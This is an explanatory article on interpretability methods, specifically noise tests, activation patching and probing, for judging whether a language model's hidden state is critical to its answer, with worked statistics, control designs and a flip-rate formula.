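# Noise tests for whether a hidden state is critical to a language model's answer

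## What does it mean for a hidden state to be critical to an answer?

A language model computes its answer through a long series of intermediate vectors called hidden states. In a noise test, a researcher adds random numbers to one of these vectors while the model is running and checks whether the answer changes. For example, a model normally completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researcher runs the prompt again and adds noise to one hidden state at the end of the landmark's name, about a third of the way through the network. Suppose the model's top prediction is now "Chicago". This change from a correct answer to an incorrect one is called a correctness flip, and it is some evidence that the disturbed state mattered.

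The example simplifies an experiment by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses the same prompt to illustrate their work on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the input vectors of the whole landmark name, while the example disturbs a single hidden state. Across 1,000 factual prompts that the model could complete, the noise cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.47%.

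### The grid of hidden states

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and its vectors are 1,600 numbers long. A hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer, so the hidden states form a grid of layers by token positions. A ten-token prompt gives GPT-2 XL 480 hidden states. Each cell of the grid is called a site, and this is where a test intervenes.

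Meng and colleagues describe what happens at each layer with a simple sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and the last two terms are the contributions of the layer's attention and of its MLP (a small feed-forward network). Each layer adds to the state rather than overwriting it, and the running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the state at any layer equals the input vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Noise that enters at layer 15 therefore stays in the sum through the later layers unless a later component adds something that cancels it.

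The MLP processes each position separately, and information moves between positions only through attention. An attention head updates a token using the states at that position and earlier ones, never later ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the last token's final state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and computes probabilities from them. If the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, noise changes a correct answer only when it eliminates the margin, which is the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor.

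In some cases, the architecture alone determines whether a hidden state can affect the answer, whatever the model has learned. Noise can spread only to later layers, and only to its own position or later ones. Noise on the landmark's name has to travel through attention to the end of the prompt before it can affect the next word. After the last layer no attention remains to carry it, so noise there cannot change the next word unless it is at the final position. The model computes the logits from the vector at that position, and Meng and colleagues note that restoring it in a damaged run brings the original prediction back completely, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the model "stores" Seattle there.

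### Interventions and probes

To intervene on a hidden state, a researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with the hidden state at a chosen site replaced by an edited version, and compares the two outputs. In the second run, the model computes everything after the edit in the usual way, but from the edited value. Both runs share the prompt, the weights and everything computed before the edit, so if the outputs differ, the edit caused the difference. Most disputes about noise tests are about how the edit caused it, which is harder to determine.

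Probes supply weaker evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the city where a landmark stands, from a hidden state. If it predicts well on new examples, the state contains that information in a form the probe can extract. But Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

Experiments have found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read from a state and whether that state affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the objects' states, yet replacing those states no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the states flipped predictions. The last-layer result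 is expected from the architecture when the prediction comes from another token. The middle-layer result is a problem for using probes as a quick first filter, because a search guided by probe accuracy would have skipped states that affected the prediction.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split inside single states. It broke activations into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

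A probe's direction can also be a poor guide for an intervention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It pushed states at layer 20 along the direction that most raised a probe's preference for a different answer, with a push 0.4 times as long as the state. None of 400 answers changed. This could mean that the model did not use the state, or only that it did not respond to the probe's direction. A cruder test, which did not depend on that direction, replaced the whole state just before the model named one candidate answer with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate with probability 0.70, against 0.09 when the replacement came from a random position, so the state affected what the model wrote next. However, the eventual answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases,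 against 0.3% with no intervention.

### What a claim of criticality has to specify

Whether a hidden state is critical depends on the outcome measured, the prompt, the site, and the kind and size of perturbation. In the swap experiment, the same edit at the same site was decisive for the next mention but barely affected the final answer. (The comparison was exploratory, with no threshold set in advance for how small an effect would count as none, so it does not prove that the final answer does not depend on the state.) The claim "this state is critical" therefore cannot be checked until these conditions are specified. A workable definition is that a site is critical if a specified perturbation there flips answers more often than matched controls do.

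Whether a hidden state appears critical can depend on how it is perturbed. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models on yes/no questions about cause and effect. Pushing the hidden state along the single direction associated with the commonsense answer was not enough to flip the model's answer, but inserting the whole state from a matched commonsense question flipped 57.1% of the wrong answers. An experimenter who tried only the push might have concluded that the hidden state was not critical.

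The choice between a random and an adversarial perturbation matters in the same way. Noise moves the hidden state in a random direction. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) instead computes, for each token of an answer, the direction that makes the token less likely, and moves the final hidden state that way. An answer may survive a large random perturbation but change under a small adversarial one.

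An outcome measure should also count broken answers separately from repaired ones, because a combined flip rate can hide a large difference between them. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) replaced activations at the first step of generation, one layer at a time, in each of a model's 28 layers. Putting activations from a hallucinating run into a correct one broke the answer in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer and 54.2% at the least effective. The reverse replacement repaired the answer in at most 33.3% of trials at any layer.

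Only part of the 33.3% repair rate is due to the content of the patch, because random patches repaired 12.5% of the hallucinated answers and 10.4% came out right with no patch at all. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) measured the same background effect by taking patches that had led a model to the correct answer and replacing each patched vector with a random one of equal length. The model still reached the correct answer in 20.7% of cases. At some sites, almost any disturbance occasionally changes the answer, so a raw count of flips without controls would make those sites look critical.

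Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt that produced them. For example, Meng and colleagues found that for most facts, the influential states in GPT-2 XL were at the last token of the subject's name. But when the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the influential states were at "Mitsubishi", and those at "Electric" had little effect.

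### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

Writers often use "critical" for three claims. An answer is sensitive to a state if disturbing the state changes the answer. A state is necessary if the model no longer gives the answer once the state's information is removed. It is sufficient if putting it into a run that would otherwise fail restores the answer.

A noise test measures sensitivity more directly than necessity, since an answer can be sensitive to a state that isn't necessary for it. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the state $h$ to $h + \delta$ without removing $h$. The answer may flip because the noise obscures something the model needed, or because $\delta$ resembles a signal that later layers respond to. In the Space Needle prompt, the state at the word "is" might contribute nothing towards "Seattle", but noise there could still push later layers towards another city.

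Conversely, an answer could depend on information in a state and still barely change when small noise is added to that state. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions within which small changes to a state barely alter the output, and a state the answer depends on could lie deep inside one.

Measurements of whole layers suggest that sensitivity to perturbation differs from importance to the answer. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) scored layers for how strongly perturbations affected them and, separately, for how much they mattered under patching. In two models the scores had a strong negative correlation, whereas two noisy measures of the same property would correlate positively. These results are layer averages, so they don't settle what happens for a single state at a single token, but they are a good reason not to assume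 that the most sensitive layers are the ones that produce the answer.

Necessity calls for removing information. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as

$$1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component replaced}}{\text{performance in the ordinary run}}$$

so that if accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score is 0.75. The choice of replacement is part of the claim. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests the necessity of single reasoning states by setting them to zero and checking whether the final answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A flip after zeroing can therefore come from the strangeness of the zero vector as well as from the missing information.

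A test of sufficiency has to start from a run that has already gone wrong. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one clean state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. That is a lot for one vector, but it shows only a limited kind of sufficiency, because the rest of the prompt was never corrupted and the restored vector already contained the results of all the clean computation below it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress the second limitation, that restoring a late component can recover an answer without repairing the earlier components that fed it.

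A hidden state can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, so both are necessary, but restoring only A in a run where both are corrupted doesn't recover it. If either A or B is enough to produce the output, restoring either one recovers it, but corrupting just one has no effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this kind of redundancy is very common in neural networks, and that tests on one component at a time systematically miss it.

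### Small noise, large noise and the neighbouring methods

Noise tests are often discussed alongside three other interventions. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or another uninformative value. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from a run on a different input. Causal tracing corrupts the input with noise, then restores individual hidden states from the clean run to see which ones recover the original answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "causal tracing" as another name for activation patching, while Heimersheim and Nanda would rather drop the term.

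All of these methods, including noise, can put a model off-distribution, meaning in a state unlike any it produces on ordinary inputs. A wrong answer from such a state may reflect a general malfunction and be weak evidence of what the original state contributed. Zhang and Nanda suspect that Gaussian noise on the input causes this problem.

The risk depends heavily on the size of the noise, and much published work uses noise that is not small. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, the model's input vectors. They needed noise this large because they found that the average effect became very small at one standard deviation. If the embeddings average out near zero, the noise vector is roughly three times as long as the embedding it is added to, so the sum is mostly noise. Zhang and Nanda call this noise "large". *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing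 of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses the factor of three.

Noise strong enough to nearly erase the input tests whether the answer flips when most of the information is gone. If the answer flips under small noise, which leaves the state largely intact, then it depended on fairly exact values. A site can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Even what counts as "large" noise varies between models. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added noise to models that run one block of layers several times. In the Ouro models, which receive the prompt only once, answers stayed intact when the noise had the same length as the prompt's embedding vectors, but the text became incoherent at four times that length. Models that receive the prompt again on every pass were largely unaffected by noise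 fifty times as long as the state it was added to.

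## How is a noise test on one hidden state carried out?

A careful noise test on a single site has eight steps:

1. Run each question twice without noise. Keep the questions that get the same answer both times, and record whether that answer is correct.
2. Choose the site, at layer $l$ and token position $i$.
3. Draw a random noise vector $\epsilon$ and scale it to a size fixed in advance.
4. Run the question again. When the model reaches the site, replace the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ with $h_i^{(l)} + \epsilon$.
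5. Let the model compute the remaining layers and finish its answer as usual.
6. Score the answer as correct, incorrect or unreadable, and note whether it differs from the clean answer (the one without noise).
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new noise vectors, and then with the other questions.
8. Repeat the test on controls, such as other sites with noise of the same relative size, and compare the flip rates.

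### Finding questions with a stable answer

Step 1 includes a second clean run because rounding can change the answer even when the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Adding many floating-point numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and on a graphics processor the order depends partly on how many prompts are processed together. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts alone a second time, a check they call the identity control, nothing changed.

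Running the clean prompt alone and then all 20 noised copies as one batch saves time, but some answers may flip because of the batching rather than the noise. Putting a zero-noise copy in the same batch and using it as the baseline fixes this.

The number format also affects how much a model's output varies. In a second experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 45 in float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched Qwen2.5-3B between the two 16-bit formats, and 19% of its final answers to grade-school maths problems changed between correct and incorrect. If a noise test didn't hold the format fixed, a 19% flip rate could not be interpreted, because the change of format could have caused it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or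 Give Me Death?*, recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run per question.

Unstable questions tend to have small margins, and noise flips the answers to such questions most easily. If they are dropped, the flip rate among the remaining questions will probably understate how fragile the model is overall, so the researcher should report how many questions step 1 removed.

### Scaling the noise

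The simplest option is to give every coordinate of the noise the same fixed standard deviation, as *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) does. However, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in $d$ dimensions has a length of about $s\sqrt{d}$, so the noise is longer in models with larger hidden states. At $s = 0.5$, its length is about 20 in GPT-2 XL, whose states have 1,600 numbers, and about 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose states have 4,096. Hidden states also differ in length between layers, so the same noise can be large relative to the state at one layer and negligible at another.

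A second option scales the noise to how much the activations vary:

$$\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations and $\alpha$ is a chosen multiple. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) uses $\alpha = 3$.

The third option sets the length of the noise to a fraction $r$ of the length of the state it disturbs. To get exactly that length, draw a Gaussian vector $g$ and rescale it:

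$$\epsilon = r\,\|h\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) uses $r = 0.2$ for its main experiments because accuracy at that level stayed within 2–5% of the model's normal accuracy.

Variance scaling and length scaling can give very different amounts of noise at the same site. Suppose the states at one site are about 100 units long but share a large common component, so they typically lie only 10 units from their average. Noise at three times that spread is 30 units long, or 30% of the state's length. At another site, where the states share no common component, the same rule gives noise three times as long as the state.

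A noise level given only as "0.2" is therefore ambiguous. Jerge and Evans use $\sigma$ for both the ratio of lengths in their calibration and the standard deviation per coordinate in their method description. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they used, a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate would give a noise vector about 12 units long, regardless of the state's length.

### Adding noise or rotating the state

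Adding noise changes the direction and length of a hidden state. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given state, so noise $r$ times as long as the state multiplies the state's length by about $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and turns it by about $\arctan r$. At $r = 0.2$, the state becomes 2% longer and turns by 11 degrees. At $r = 3$, it becomes more than three times as long and turns by 72 degrees.

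The extra length also weakens the effect of later layers. Transformers usually normalise a state before a layer reads it, which removes the length from that layer's input, but later layers add their outputs to the unnormalised sum. If the sum is three times as long, each output changes its direction less.

A researcher who wants to disturb only the direction can rotate the state instead. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* uses

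$$\tilde{h} = \|h\|\left(c\,\hat{h} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\hat{u}\right)$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the state's direction, $\hat{u}$ is a random direction perpendicular to it, and $c$ is the cosine similarity between the old and new states. At $c = 1$ nothing changes, and at $c = 0$ only the length survives. The study applied this to about 65,000 states that had produced a correct answer when transplanted into another run. At a cosine of 0.75, 82.5% of them still worked, and the share fell to 67.0% at 0.5 and 33.3% at 0.25. With a completely random direction it was the 20.7% mentioned earlier. The gradual decline is informative, since a test at $c = 0$ alone could not distinguish a state that tolerates moderate errors from one that tolerates almost none.

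### One token or every token

A test of one site should add noise only once. During generation, a model normally stores what attention needs from earlier tokens, so after noise is added to a prompt token, attention at every later token uses the disturbed version. If the code instead recomputes the whole prompt at each step, it has to add the same noise vector every time, or the disturbance will change during the answer.

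A common way to add the noise is with a hook, a function that runs whenever the model computes a given layer. If the hook stays active after the prompt, it also adds noise to every token the model generates. That is a valid test of whether the layer tolerates continual noise, but a flip in the answer can no longer be traced to one token. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* disturbs every token of a sentence at every layer. This suits its purpose of testing whether a model can detect noise, but it cannot locate a critical site. Jerge and Evans add noise only to the first hidden state after the prompt, because they want several lines of reasoning to diverge from a common start.

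Averaging over questions requires using corresponding positions in each prompt. Token 12 may be part of a name in one prompt and a comma in the next, so it makes more sense to define the position by its role, such as the last token of the subject's name.

### Decoding and scoring the answer

Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, is the easiest choice because it leaves the noise as the only deliberate source of randomness. With ordinary sampling, the answer can change even without noise. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and the clean run was correct, 30% of later runs will be wrong even if the noise has no effect.

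Matched seeds reduce this problem. The clean run and the noised run use the same random numbers to pick their tokens, so if the noise leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the two runs produce the same text. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, analyse this method for comparisons between models. Applied to a noise test, with $C$ and $N$ equal to 1 when the clean and noised answers are correct and 0 otherwise, their result is

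$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(C-N) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{matched}}(C-N) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{matched}}(C,N)$$

Suppose both runs are correct 70% of the time. With separate seeds, the variance of the difference is 0.42. If matched seeds make the runs disagree on only 4% of trials, the variance drops to 0.04, and about a tenth as many trials give the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples with matched seeds when they compared different models. The reduction could be larger for two runs of the same model, at least when the noise is small.

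Scoring is simplest when the answer is a single token. For longer answers, the test should compare final answers rather than wording. When Du and colleagues switched number formats in Qwen2.5-3B, the text of 82% of outputs changed, but correctness changed on only 19% of maths problems. One different token early in an answer can lead to different sentences that reach the same number.

Strong noise can also make the model produce text with no readable answer. The flip rate understates the damage if the researcher discards these outputs, and may mostly measure incoherence if they are counted as wrong. Putting them in a separate category avoids both problems.

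### Counting broken and repaired answers separately

For $N$ questions with $K$ noise draws each, the flip rate for any change of answer is

$$F = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{q,k} \neq \hat{y}_{q,0}\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_{q,0}$ is the clean answer to question $q$, $\hat{y}_{q,k}$ is the answer under noise draw $k$, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The disruption rate, which Cheng and Zhang use in their study of how models learn tasks from examples in the prompt, is based on accuracy instead:

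$$D = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{noised accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The two can differ widely, because accuracy reflects only the difference between broken and repaired answers. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, distinguishes five outcomes for each item. Here they are for an invented test of 200 questions with one noise draw each:

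| Clean answer | Noised answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 102 |
| Correct | Wrong (broken) | 18 |
| Wrong | Correct (repaired) | 15 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 56 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 9 |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 58.5%, a disruption rate of 2.5%, but 42 answers changed, a flip rate of 21%. Accuracy changed little because the noise broke 15% of the correct answers and repaired about 19% of the wrong ones. Accuracy alone would therefore make the site look unimportant.

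In real tests, too, accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. *perturber* (2026) made small edits to the wording of multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning. One type of edit left accuracy almost unchanged on every model, although around fifty answers changed on each. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that process images, points out that every changed answer to a yes/no question is also a change in correctness, so accuracy stays the same only if as many answers become right as become wrong.

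Random guessing also breaks and repairs answers at different rates. If noise made a model guess at random on questions with four options, it would break 75% of the correct answers and repair 25% of the wrong ones. A 25% repair rate would therefore not be evidence that the original state had prevented the right answer. If the test includes only questions the model first answered correctly, no answers can be repaired, and the disruption rate equals the share of broken answers.

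### How many draws and questions?

If 20 noise draws produce no flip, the true flip rate could still be considerable. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of 20 draws in a row without a flip is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a flip rate of up to about 14%. It takes 59 draws without a flip to bring this limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. The limit applies only to that question, site and noise size.

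Drawing more noise samples per question does not make up for having few questions. If a test uses 50 questions with 20 draws each, and noise always flips the answers to 5 questions and never flips the other 45, the flip rate is 10%. Treating the 1,000 trials as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But the draws within each question all agree, so the test has only 50 independent observations and the margin is about 8 points. A simple remedy is to bootstrap whole questions by recomputing the flip rate on many random resamples of the questions, keeping each question's draws together.

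When a site and its control are tested on the same questions, the comparison should be paired as well. Suppose noise at the site breaks 14 answers that survive noise at the control, while noise at the control breaks 4 that survive noise at the site. Only these 18 questions, where the outcomes differ, help show which site is more sensitive. If the two were equally sensitive, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen about 3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Du and colleagues use to compare correctness before and after an intervention.

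### Searching many sites

A sweep over 32 layers and 50 token positions tests 1,600 sites. With 20 noise draws on each of 50 questions, it needs 1.6 million noised runs. Researchers are therefore strongly tempted to use fewer trials per site, which makes it less certain that the top-ranked site really has the largest effect.

Suppose that every site has the same true flip rate of 5%, so none is special, and that each is tested in 20 independent trials. The sites will average one flip each, but about four of the 1,600 will show five or more by luck, so the top site will appear to have a flip rate of at least 25%. If the researcher calls a site critical whenever its result has less than a 5% probability under chance, up to 80 sites could qualify by luck alone.

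*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a vivid example of this mistake.

The 2025 paper takes its name from a neuroscience study that found apparent brain responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It analysed an untrained language model with random weights and looked for links between the model's activations and whether film reviews were positive. Some combinations of layer and component passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons removes such findings. The strictest common one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 1,600 tests here, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 1,600, or about 0.00003. With a background flip rate of 5%, a site would need at least 8 flips in 20 trials to pass.

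It is usually better to confirm the result on held-out questions. The researcher uses one set of questions to find the top site, then tests only that site on new questions. With 100 new questions, one draw each and a background flip rate of 5%, chance would produce 10 or more flips only about 3% of the time. The second test also gives a fairer estimate of the site's flip rate, because the site came top in the first test partly by chance.

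### Choosing controls

When an experiment adds a chosen vector to a hidden state, the usual control is to add a random vector of equal length. *Latent Introspection* (2026) inserted vectors for particular concepts into a model and measured whether it became more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an insertion. On average, the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points, and random vectors of equal length raised it by 0.24 points. But under one of the 16 prompt wordings, the random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, so averaging the control over prompts can hide a prompt that responds to almost any disturbance.

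Another comparison is to intervene at other layers. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, an intervention at layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B flipped 32 of 204 answers. Across the models tested, the same kind of intervention at control layers flipped at most 3 of 215, and random directions flipped none.

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used a fuller set of controls. The researchers wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. For each family, they measured the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when the detail changed. They then knocked out four attention heads at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, on 20 families with large drops, and calculated how much of the drop disappeared, with a recovery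 of 1 meaning all of it. The recovery was 1.87, which means that the knockout reversed the drop. With each family's score capped at 1, the recovery was 0.97.

This was not a noise test, since random perturbations served only as a control and the outcome was a probability rather than a flip. But the controls address alternative explanations that noise tests face too:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Recovery |
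|---|---|---|
| Twenty random perturbations of equal norm at the same site | Any disturbance of this size has the effect | 0.021 |
| The same knockout at layer 10 | The layer does not matter | 0.374 |
| Activations from an unrelated family | Any replacement has the effect | −0.037 |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | The effect depends on the answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from a stable family with an irrelevant detail | The effect is not specific to sensitive problems | 0.590 |

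As a sixth control, Mishra and colleagues checked whether the knockout had simply impaired the model in general. It had not, as accuracy on 40 other families went from 70.0% to 71.3%.

The random perturbations were a weak control. The knockout's effect was about ninety times as large as theirs, but only about three times as large as that of activations from stable families. Head 11 alone produced nearly the whole effect. Mishra and colleagues attribute 68% of its contribution specifically to sensitivity, after subtracting the effect of the stable families' activations.

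The perturbation in a noise test is already random, so adding another random vector at the same site repeats the test and does not provide a control. The test must instead be compared with adding the same amount of noise at other layers and positions, and with replacing the hidden state with states from other questions. The damage check is still needed, and it is done by adding noise at the corresponding site in unrelated questions.

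Mishra and colleagues also tried the four heads on ten families they had not used to choose those heads. The average recovery was 2.18, higher than before, but almost all of it came from the five families with a plainly irrelevant variable. Of the other five, which restated a quantity in different units, four recovered less than 0.35. The average alone would have suggested that the result held for both types.

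When they tried to repeat the experiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the average recovery was 1.75, close to the figure for Qwen, but the 95% interval ran from −3.46 to 6.65. This shows a weakness of ratios. Recovery is divided by the original drop, so when that drop is small, minor changes produce very large scores. The disruption rate has the same problem when clean accuracy is low. If a model answers 2 of 20 questions correctly and noise makes it get one of those wrong, the disruption rate is 50%.

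## How much noise does it take to flip an answer?

The amount of noise needed to flip an answer depends mainly on the margin and on how strongly the hidden state at the site affects that margin. For small noise, a simple formula gives the flip rate from these two quantities. It also explains why a perturbation in a chosen direction can flip an answer when random noise with a larger norm does not.

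### A formula for two possible answers

Suppose the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer, and the correct one leads by a margin $m$.

The gradient $g$ of the margin has one number for each coordinate of the hidden state, giving the rate at which the margin changes as that coordinate increases. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$m(h+\delta) \approx m(h) + g\cdot\delta$$

The dot product multiplies each coordinate of the perturbation by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the results. If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate, coordinate $i$ contributes a variance of $\sigma^2 g_i^2$. These variances add up to $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, so the margin changes by a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|g\|$. The answer flips if this change is below $-m$, which has probability

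$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\|g\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. When the standard deviation of the change equals the margin, the flip rate is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16%.

The same formula gives the chance that noise repairs an incorrect answer, with $m$ as the incorrect answer's lead. To first order, noise therefore repairs answers as easily as it breaks them. If a test finds more broken answers than repaired ones, the model's correct answers may simply have had larger margins.

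The formula depends on knowing how the noise is distributed. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) derives a version for independent noise on the two logits, where $\|g\|$ is $\sqrt{2}$. For rounding errors in a common 16-bit format, this version predicted a flip rate of 1.36%, but 10,000 trials on random matrices produced no flips. Yashwanth attributes this to correlation between the errors, since an error that raises both logits equally leaves the margin unchanged. In a noise test, the researcher chooses the noise distribution, so this problem doesn't arise at the site where the noise is added.

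### Random and chosen directions

The most efficient perturbation points directly against the gradient. It lowers the margin by $\|g\|$ times its own length, so to first order the shortest perturbation that reaches a tie has length

$$\|\delta_{\min}\| = \frac{m}{\|g\|}$$

Random noise of length $L$ in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $L/\sqrt{d}$ in each coordinate, so it moves the margin by about $L\|g\|/\sqrt{d}$. A perturbation of the same length along the gradient $g$ moves the margin by $L\|g\|$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times as far, or 64 times for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

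In research on image classifiers, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's decision, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are flat enough. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of $k$ dimensions, the factor falls to $\sqrt{d/k}$, so searching 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest one.

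Measurements on hidden states also show this gap. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) examined a small grid-world model with a hidden state of 64 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 8. Among perturbations of length 0.5, the worst moved the output by 0.840 and random ones by 0.095 on average, a ratio of about 9. *When Context Changes* (2026) examined language models that had failed to use an updated value. A targeted change to the final-layer state became more effective as its strength increased, but a random change of equal size did not.

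### A worked example

In an invented example, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and a length of 64, so a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 1. The gradient has length 0.5, and the margin is 2.

Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 6.4, a tenth of the state's length. The resulting change in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a flip would take a change of 40 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $10^{-350}$. Yet a perturbation of length 4 pointing against the gradient reduces the margin to zero, and a slightly longer one flips the answer.

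The shorter perturbation has a larger effect because its changes all push the margin the same way. If the gradient is equally large in every coordinate, the perturbation of length 4 changes each of the 4,096 coordinates by only 0.0625, but together these changes reduce the margin by 2 logits. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the margin would typically move by about 0.03 logits.

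Random noise must have $\sigma = 4$ to flip the answer 16% of the time. Noise that large is 256 units long, four times the length of the state, so very little of the original state is left. If the margin were 0.05 instead of 2, $\sigma = 0.1$ would be enough.

| $\sigma$ | Noise length ÷ state length | Flip rate at margin 2 | Flip rate at margin 0.5 | Flip rate at margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
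| 0.1 | 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.003% | 16% | 46% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 31% | 48% |
| 4 | 4 | 16% | 40% | 49% |
| 16 | 16 | 40% | 48% | 50% |

The formula never gives a flip rate above 50%, since very large noise makes the choice between two answers random. If noise flips 80% of correct yes/no answers, it must be pushing the model systematically towards the wrong answer.

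For a margin of 2, the flip rate is almost zero until the noise is as long as the state, then rises quickly. Jerge and Evans found a curve of this general shape when they measured accuracy in five models with noise up to 50 times as long as the state. Accuracy was fairly stable at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. They suggest that noise overwhelms the signal beyond a critical threshold, which may be right. Activation plateaus (regions where perturbations barely change the output) would also produce a flat start. However, the formula gives a similar curve without any threshold.

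The noise-to-state ratio alone is not enough to predict the effect, because the gradient differs between sites and models. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) added noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the activations to every token at one layer, then measured how well a detector could tell whether a model was relying on memory or on a supplied text. The noise lowered the detector's area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.300 at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-14B but by only 0.001 at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B.

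### Sensitive sites and near-ties

At a given noise level, the formula depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $\|g\|$. A high flip rate can therefore mean that the site strongly affects the answer, or that the two answers were almost tied before the noise.

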